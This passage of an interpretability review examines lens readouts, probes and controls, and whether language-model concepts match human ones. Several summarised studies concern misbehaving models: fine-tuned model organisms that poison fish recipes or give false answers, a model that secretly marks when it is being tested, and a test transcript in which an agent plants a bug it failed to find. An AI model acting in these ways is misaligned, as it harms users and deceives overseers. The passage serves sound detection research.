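Shuffling labels can also rule out an alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish hidden states that led to success from those that led to failure. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

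Another option is to use matched prompts that differ only in the concept. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used 16 pairs of customer records. In each pair, one customer was entitled to something under a policy and the other was not. The study used the Jacobian lens to measure the logit of "yes" minus that of "no" at set positions, averaged over a range of layers. Comparing the two records in a pair cancels out a general bias of the lens toward "yes". For the "steward" example, one could replace the gendered pairs with pairs such as "doctor: hospital, teacher: school" and check whether "steward" still appears after "pilot:".

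### A word list for a hidden behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used several of these controls together on versions of Qwen3-14B that had learned unusual behaviours from fine-tuning. One had learned to name former German cities, such as Danzig, in reply to questions about numbers, and then also began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history. Another put poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, and a third gave false answers to trivia questions. The researchers wanted to know whether these behaviours left a trace when the models processed ordinary, unrelated prompts.

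They took each model's average hidden state on ordinary prompts and subtracted the original model's average on the same prompts. They projected the difference with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 100 tokens matched a list of words for that behaviour. At layer 32 of 40, the German-cities model had 12 matches, and the other two had none.

A zero could mean that the lens cannot find the content at all. As a positive control, Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the measurement on prompts from the fine-tuning data, where the difference should contain the behaviour. The fish-recipe model then had 10 matches, so its zero on ordinary prompts is reasonable evidence that the behaviour leaves little readable trace there.

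Chance does not explain the 12 matches. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random top 100 would contain on average about 0.04 matches for a list of 50 tokens. The researchers counted any token that contained a listed string, so "lie" also matched "client" and "believe". But even 1,000 acceptable tokens would give only about 0.8 matches.

Selection is a greater concern. Kutsyk and Zieliński added German, Chinese and Japanese words because these languages dominated the top 100. The top tokens on the list for the German-cities model include "Hallo", "GmbH" (a type of company) and "Entwicklung" ("development"). Few people would choose these words in advance to detect nationalism or old city names, so at least some of them probably came from the readouts. The trace is still convincing without them because "Germany", "German" and "Deutschland" also appeared, but the count of 12 is too high.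 The words also point to Germany and its language rather than to nationalism.

Each model was compared only with its own list. Applying the German list to the other two models would show whether fine-tuning tends to promote German words regardless of the training data. Building a list from one half of the prompts and testing it on the other half would address the selection problem.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also ran a check that did not depend on the list, in which they added each difference back into the fine-tuned model while it answered 12 questions about its own behaviour. The German-cities model then described its behaviour correctly on three more questions than before, while the other two models did worse. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the readout.

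A comparison with randomised vectors would have been useful, and the paper already has such vectors from another experiment. That experiment trained an add-on to make a model describe its behaviour by aligning its states with directions for that behaviour. Randomly rotating these directions, while keeping their lengths and the angles between layers, reduced correct reports from 16.6% to zero. Projecting the rotated vectors through the lens would show how many matches come from vectors of the same size that are unrelated to the behaviour.

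### Word lists tested against a known state

With good controls, the absence of words can also be informative. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement in a marked part of the prompt as true. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and their Chinese equivalents, in Jacobian lens readouts to check whether the model still represented false statements as false.

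In the original model, the count was much higher with a false statement than with no statement, so the lens and the list could detect the model's disbelief. In the trained model, the count was about the same for false and true statements. Sutradhar and Roger had fitted the lens on the original model, so training could have stopped it from working, but it still found these words when models trained to believe a single false fact dealt with other false facts. It is unclear whether the training removed the model's disbelief or only its tendency to represent disbelief in these words.

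A sensible word list can also fail. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised that someone was testing it, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They used the presence or absence of the symbol to label each prompt. They scored hidden states from before the symbol by the probability that the Jacobian lens gave to words about evaluation, words about deployment and unrelated control words, using layers chosen without looking at the labels.

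None of the scores predicted the symbol reliably. Applying 22 scoring methods at 11 points in the text gave 242 combinations. If the combinations were independent and none of them worked, about 12 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level, and someone who reported only the best one could have presented it as a detector. The failure shows that words about testing can be present in or absent from a readout whether or not the model goes on to treat the prompt as a test. It doesn't show that the model had no internal sign of being tested, since it may have recognised some tests only later in the text.

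### Right answers that disappear in late layers

A word read from the middle layers may pass every check against chance and still differ from the model's final output. When that word is the correct answer, researchers sometimes take it as a sign that the model knew the answer and then suppressed it.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, reached this conclusion about letter counting. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly. Yet linear probes recovered the correct count from the last token of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong.

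The researchers did not use control tasks, because no word appeared in both the training and test data. That split rules out memorising words. But each letter had its own probe, so a probe could succeed by using spelling information in the hidden state, even if the model had not counted the letter in the question. A good control would be to decode the count of a letter that the prompt did not ask about. If that worked equally well, the probes would be finding spelling information and not a suppressed answer.

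For the later layers, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct one. This gap grew sharply at the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute 9 percentage points of it to the last layer's attention heads and 8 to its multilayer perceptron. But they measured the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must finish ahead. If the wrong answer "1" and the correct answer "2" each have a probability of 1% in a middle layer and end at 60% and 30%, the gap grows by 30 points even though "2" becomes thirty times as likely. The gap can therefore grow because the model is becoming more confident, even if the later layers don't overwrite a correct answer.

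Their patching results are better evidence of suppression, though on a smaller scale. They ran Qwen on an altered prompt, but replaced the output of one attention head in the last layer with that head's output from the original prompt. This moved the model further from the original prompt's correct answer, so the head seems to suppress correct answers.

A study of an optical illusion appears to show a clearer reversal. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a picture of a slanted line with a column of 11 dots to its right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. People's average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots, and only 6 of 131 people answered correctly. Five vision-language models made errors in the same direction.

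The researchers applied the logit lens to the 64 language layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, after starting the model's answer in different ways.

| Start of the answer | Layers 35–45 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | "1" leads | centred on "5" |
| "The line would hit dot number" | "1" leads | centred on "5" |
| "The topmost dot is the" | "1" leads | "1", with 94% |
| "The number five is the" | "5" appears | "5" |

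Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the model forms the correct answer in the middle layers and then replaces it when the wording asks for a visual judgment. The different starts are a useful control because they show that the late change depends on the wording, but they don't show that the "1" in the middle layers came from the picture. The test used only one picture, and its correct answer was always 1, so the model may simply favour "1" until later layers compute the number, much as Qwen2.5-3B favoured "1" when it counted letters. Another digit can take the lead, as "five" does in the last prompt, but that prompt names the digit.

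Across 68 pictures, separate probes recovered the angle of the line from the model's image encoder with an average error of about 2 degrees. The information needed for the right answer therefore reaches the language layers, but the probes don't show whether those layers work out where the line would hit. Watanabe and colleagues recommend using pictures in which the correct dot is in the middle of the column. If the leading digit in layers 35 to 45 changed from "1" to "6" when the correct dot did, that would be strong evidence that the model had found the answer.

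Even then, the readout would not show why the answer disappeared. "Eight" also replaces "spider" in later layers, because the model has already used "spider". A wrong early guess can disappear because later layers correct it. To call a word an overruled answer, researchers would first have to show that the middle-layer readout is right more often than the final output, over many questions with different answers, including those the model gets right. Belrose and colleagues found this pattern when they gave models examples with wrong labels. Researchers would then have to disable the late components that seem to overrule the answer and check whether accuracy improves. A model that merely switched from always answering "1" to always answering "2" would fail that test.

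## From readable words to inherited human concepts

Suppose that a readout passes every check so far. "France" appears in the middle layers when it should, and exchanging its direction for that of "China" changes the model's answers to match. It is tempting to conclude that the model has the human concept of France and learned it from human text. The full argument is:

1. The words in a model's vocabulary come from human text.
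2. Hidden states in the middle layers align with the directions for those words.
3. The model reasons through the aligned directions.
4. Therefore the model's concepts are human concepts, inherited from human text.

The opening premise is true, but little follows from it. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before training begins, and it determines only which labels are available to a readout, not what the model does with them.

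The alignment premise is only partly true. Word directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude's states, and part of how these directions are arranged doesn't depend on what the middle layers have learned. Murphy and Brostow measured how similar the directions for each pair of words are in one language model, then compared the result with other models. Their score, called CKA, is about 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for matching ones. In late layers, models from different families scored 0.78. When they gave the layers random weights but kept the trained output matrix, the score was still 0.57, because residual connections carry a state through random layers almost unchanged.

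As for reasoning, the exchange experiments support the premise for some concepts, such as countries, much better than for others, such as animals.

Even if all three premises were true without exception, the argument would still need a fourth, that a state aligned with a human word represents what people mean by that word. If every token in the training text were replaced with its own fixed code number, the model would learn the same things, because software already converts tokens to numbers before the model processes them. Its readouts would then be lists of numbers, which nobody would call human vocabulary. They would become readable only when someone looked up the string for each number. Anything human about the model's concepts must therefore lie in how the model groups and uses the tokens, which the readout alone doesn't show.

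### Why words might be convenient

A language model would benefit from internal states that align with tokens, whatever its concepts are. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers two explanations of this kind. The simpler one is that a model can act only by producing tokens, so every internal computation that matters must eventually affect one. If intermediate results are already in a format close to the vocabulary, later layers have less translating to do.

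Alternatively, words may be convenient for the middle layers because a language model's input and output have the same format. People take in sights and sounds and produce movements, so the brain has to convert between very different formats. A language model mostly reads and writes tokens, so the simplest format for the steps in between may be tokens too.

Neither explanation requires human concepts. By the same reasoning, a model trained only to continue lists of chess moves should keep its states close to the directions for moves.

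Gurnee and colleagues predict that language models able to generate images could develop a visual component in the part of the state they reason with. Both explanations lead to this prediction if the model also takes images as input. A model that takes in images but writes only text would help distinguish the explanations. Its middle layers should be as verbal for images as for text if only the output matters, but less verbal for images if the match between input and output matters.

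One of the paper's training experiments supports a close link between what a model might say and how it reasons. The researchers took unfinished transcripts of tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on replies that applied Anthropic's written principles. They then tested the model without the question. In one test, the transcript showed an agent that had failed to find a software bug and then planted one, and the model had to summarise its progress. Training reduced the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score back to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

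In a second test, where instructions told the model to deceive users, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 word directions from the trained model raised it to 0.23. This is weaker evidence, because removing those directions also made the original model more deceptive. Even so, teaching the model what to say if asked also changed its behavior when nobody asked, and much of that change depended on word directions.

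The experiment also shows that text can put content into those directions, but it doesn't establish whether the model's "honest" covers the same cases as the human word.

### Two systems that both read out "bird"

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. Two systems can use the same label with different extensions. Suppose system A labels an animal a bird if it has feathers, while system B does so if it has a backbone and can fly.

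| Animal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | bird | bird |
| Penguin | bird | not a bird |
| Bat | not a bird | bird |

Both readouts could give "bird" at the same layer with the same probability on a prompt about robins. A researcher would find the difference between them only by testing less clear cases, such as penguins and bats. Most demonstrations of the lenses use clear cases, so they show little about a concept's boundaries.

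Two systems that agree on which animals are birds can still differ in typicality, which is how good an example of a category something is. For most people, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. A system C could accept the same animals as A but treat penguins as the best examples. The two systems could then draw different inferences from the word "bird". If a story mentions a bird without naming its species, A might expect it to fly and C might expect it to swim.

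### How model categories compare with human ones

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the categories of more than 40 models with human judgments from three psychology studies from the 1970s. The models ranged from early word vectors to language models with 72 billion parameters. The studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing, and people rated how typical each item was of its category.

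To compare category boundaries, the researchers sorted each model's vectors for the items into as many groups as there were human categories. They used k-means clustering, which groups vectors that lie close to a shared centre. They measured the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for identical groupings. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. The models therefore group everyday things broadly as people do, though far from perfectly.

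The match does not require a large language model. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn one fixed vector per word from the words that occur near it, scored about as well as many modern models. Simple statistics of human text evidently contain enough information to recover many human categories.

The match on typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between each item's vector and its category's vector, such as "robin" and "bird". With input vectors, the rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The correlation was generally even lower at the layers with the best clusters.

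This is some evidence that models do not organise categories internally the way people do, but only if cosine similarity is the right measure. As the "mouse" example showed, two states can be almost parallel and still lead to different predictions. A model could treat robins as more typical than penguins without placing "robin" closer to "bird". A more direct test would measure how strongly later layers respond to "bird" in contexts about each animal, or how readily the model generalises from each animal to birds.

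Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress categories more efficiently than people do, at the cost of detail. They score a grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance from an item to its group's centre)

Lower scores are better. I(X; C) is how much information an item's group gives about which item it is. With 1,024 items in 32 equal groups, identifying an item takes 10 bits, and knowing its group provides 5 of them. The second term, weighted by β, measures how spread out the groups are.

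The models' groups scored better than the human categories. But the formula uses distances between model vectors, which k-means is designed to minimize. People did not choose their categories to be compact in a model's vector space, so the human categories were at a disadvantage. The comparison shows that the two groupings differ, as the clustering result had already shown, but it is weak evidence that models lose detail that people keep.

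### Concepts without a human word

The systems in the "bird" example used a word that people have, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that models also have concepts that people lack. Their main examples come from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised experts, and the general idea behind it may still have no human name. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some concepts that human vocabulary lacks.

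A readout would give familiar words even for a concept that people have no word for. Suppose a model groups legal disclaimers with sarcasm because the literal words of both are a poor guide to what follows. The readout might give "irony" and "disclaimer", and a reader would probably choose one of them as the concept's name.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim warn that such labels encourage confirmation bias. They mention the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an earlier OpenAI model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They suggest a separate name for the machine's version of sentiment, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet examined.

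These examples don't show how common unnamed concepts are in language models. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it had no human descriptions to absorb, whereas a language model learns mainly from texts in which people use their own categories. The authors assume, rather than show, that human and machine concepts differ. But they argue against the view that larger models will automatically converge on human concepts, because small, meaningless changes to a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and systems with superhuman abilities may have more concepts we lack.

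*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) later tested new words as a way to communicate with models. The researchers added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that word's input vector. For example, the model learned to answer in one sentence when the prompt used the new word to describe the requested answer. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's explanation.

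For seven simple properties, such as short, flattering or wrong answers, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The model's longer descriptions closed 83% on average, but the best single-word synonym closed only 39%. A single existing word can therefore miss much of what a longer description captures, which is a problem for readouts made of single tokens. People had chosen all seven properties, so the experiment does not show that the model had concepts unknown to us.

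One of the synonyms Gemma offered for the one-sentence word was "lack", a familiar word with an unfamiliar use. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, also gave shorter replies, with the median falling from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms".

The finding came from an informal experiment, and the odd phrasing could explain some of the effect, since another unexpected noun in that position might also disrupt a normal reply. The experiment covered only one kind of request and doesn't show that "lack" means something different to the models in ordinary sentences. But it suggests that readouts could mislead, because someone who saw "lack" in a middle layer before a short answer would probably look for something missing and overlook brevity.

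### Inner layers and human reading

Some evidence does favour human-like processing in the middle of a network. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used the logit lens and the tuned lens to predict how people read. They applied the lenses to 21 open models with up to 66 billion parameters and calculated the surprisal of each word in a text:

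surprisal = −log p(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. People tend to spend longer on surprising words. The researchers therefore tested how much the current word's surprisal improved a prediction of human reading data. The prediction already used the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, and the surprisal of those two earlier words.

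Earlier studies, which used only the final layer, had found that larger models often predicted reading times worse than smaller ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that inner layers usually did better than the last. On a set of stories where people pressed a button to reveal each word, logit-lens surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of reading times more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. At their best layers, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones.

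Larger models tend to have more layers, so choosing the best one gives them more chances at a high score. But for reading times, the larger models' result does not depend on one lucky layer, because typically about 80% of their inner layers beat the best score that any final layer in the same model family achieved under the logit lens.

The most predictive layers also varied with the human measure. Early layers best predicted fast responses, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word. Later layers were usually better for the N400, a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and for a task where people choose between two possible next words. On the same stories as before, the last fifth of the layers did about 20 times better than the first fifth at predicting how long this choice took.

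The apparent parallel between layers and stages of human reading can be explained more simply for the early layers. The earlier a layer was, the more its surprisals resembled those of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers resemble people because both make limited use of context. A bigram model can do this without any concept of what the text is about. The comparison also uses only the probability of the word that came next, so it would not detect an intermediate concept such as "spider".

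The pattern also has exceptions. In tests of multilingual models on 13 languages, the best layers usually still came before the last one, but they were deeper than in the English experiments. Larger models still did worse in several languages. The study is good evidence that middle layers contain predictions that match some human expectations, but it provides little evidence about whether they contain human concepts.

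### What language and vision models agree on

Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation maps the word directions of one language model fairly well onto those of another, which raises the question of where the similarity comes from. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a perfect fit would mean that the relations between all the words are the same in both models and only the coordinates differ. For example, if "dog" and "cat" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in one model and (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) in another, a quarter turn maps the first pair onto the second, and the cosine between the two words is 0.8 in both models.

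Language models all learn from human text, so we cannot tell whether they agree because of the text or because of the world itself. When Murphy and Brostow removed what they could predict from word co-occurrence counts and GloVe vectors, the agreement score fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Simple word associations therefore explain little of the agreement, but richer patterns in text could explain the rest.

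Rotated directions can also carry information about an object's appearance, as well as its name. The researchers took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the part of Qwen3-VL-2B that processes images. When they added such differences to one half of a picture, the model named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. In a separate test on whole pictures, they asked about visual attributes without naming the object. The answers shifted to fit the new object on 74% of the questions, compared with 6% without the change.

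That is better evidence for a shared concept than a matching label would be, because some of the concept's consequences came with it. But Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, so the agreement in both models could come from human descriptions.

This route was not available to the image classifiers that never saw text, but their agreement with language models was much coarser, and most of it was shared across related categories. Among closely related categories, the right one responded most strongly in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Shani and colleagues also found better agreement on broad categories than on the structure within them.

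Murphy and Brostow extended the comparison to video. They used eight video models that had learned to sort clips into 400 human actions, such as playing the guitar, from categories that were numbered but not named. They compared these models' directions for 40 actions with those of five text-only language models. In every pairing, the directions agreed more than they did with shuffled labels. But people had chosen the 400 actions and labelled the clips.

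V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, comes closer to learning from the world alone. Its main network learned to predict hidden parts of videos without any labels, and Meta then trained a small classifier on top to recognise 174 actions. Murphy and Brostow traced directions back through the classifier into the main network. These directions matched those of two models trained with labels as closely as those two models' directions matched each other. Giving the main network random weights sharply reduced the match, so the network had learned useful structure from video. But the classifier had learned human labels, and the comparison included only video models.

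The directions in image models trained without labels did not match, even with simple classifiers added, but Murphy and Brostow still found agreement in how these models arrange their hidden states. This suggests that the world, or at least the part of it that people photograph, may supply much of the arrangement, while labels or text may determine which distinctions matter for the output. Murphy and Brostow themselves conjecture that models recover the same relations because they learn from different views of one world, but they do not test this.

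### Inherited from text or found in the world

There is little doubt that a language model's concept of "France" comes from human records. Borders, capitals and currencies exist because people agreed on them, so a model can have learned about them only from those records. No amount of video of the French landscape would reveal that the country once used the franc. Exchanging word directions also worked most reliably for countries, so the best causal evidence is about concepts that a model could hardly have learned any other way.

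Either explanation works for "spider". Spiders differ from other animals whether or not anyone writes about them, so a learner with enough pictures might group them together without help. Agreement on such categories is therefore weak evidence for inheritance. The evidence that simple concepts are common to several languages is weak for the same reason, since German and Chinese speakers both have a word for lemons partly because both encounter lemons.

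Learning from people also does not guarantee that a model's concepts match theirs. Word2Vec and GloVe learned entirely from human text, yet the similarities between their vectors correlated only modestly with human typicality ratings. A language model could likewise learn the word "bird" from people and apply it to different things than they do.

The most informative categories are those that vary from place to place. For example, Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, where English has one. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on Russian and English text, then test how each treats shades near the Russian boundary, including in tasks that don't ask for a colour name. If only the Russian-trained model treated the two blues as different kinds, it would have inherited the distinction from text. If both models did, their readouts would still show different words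 for the same categories.
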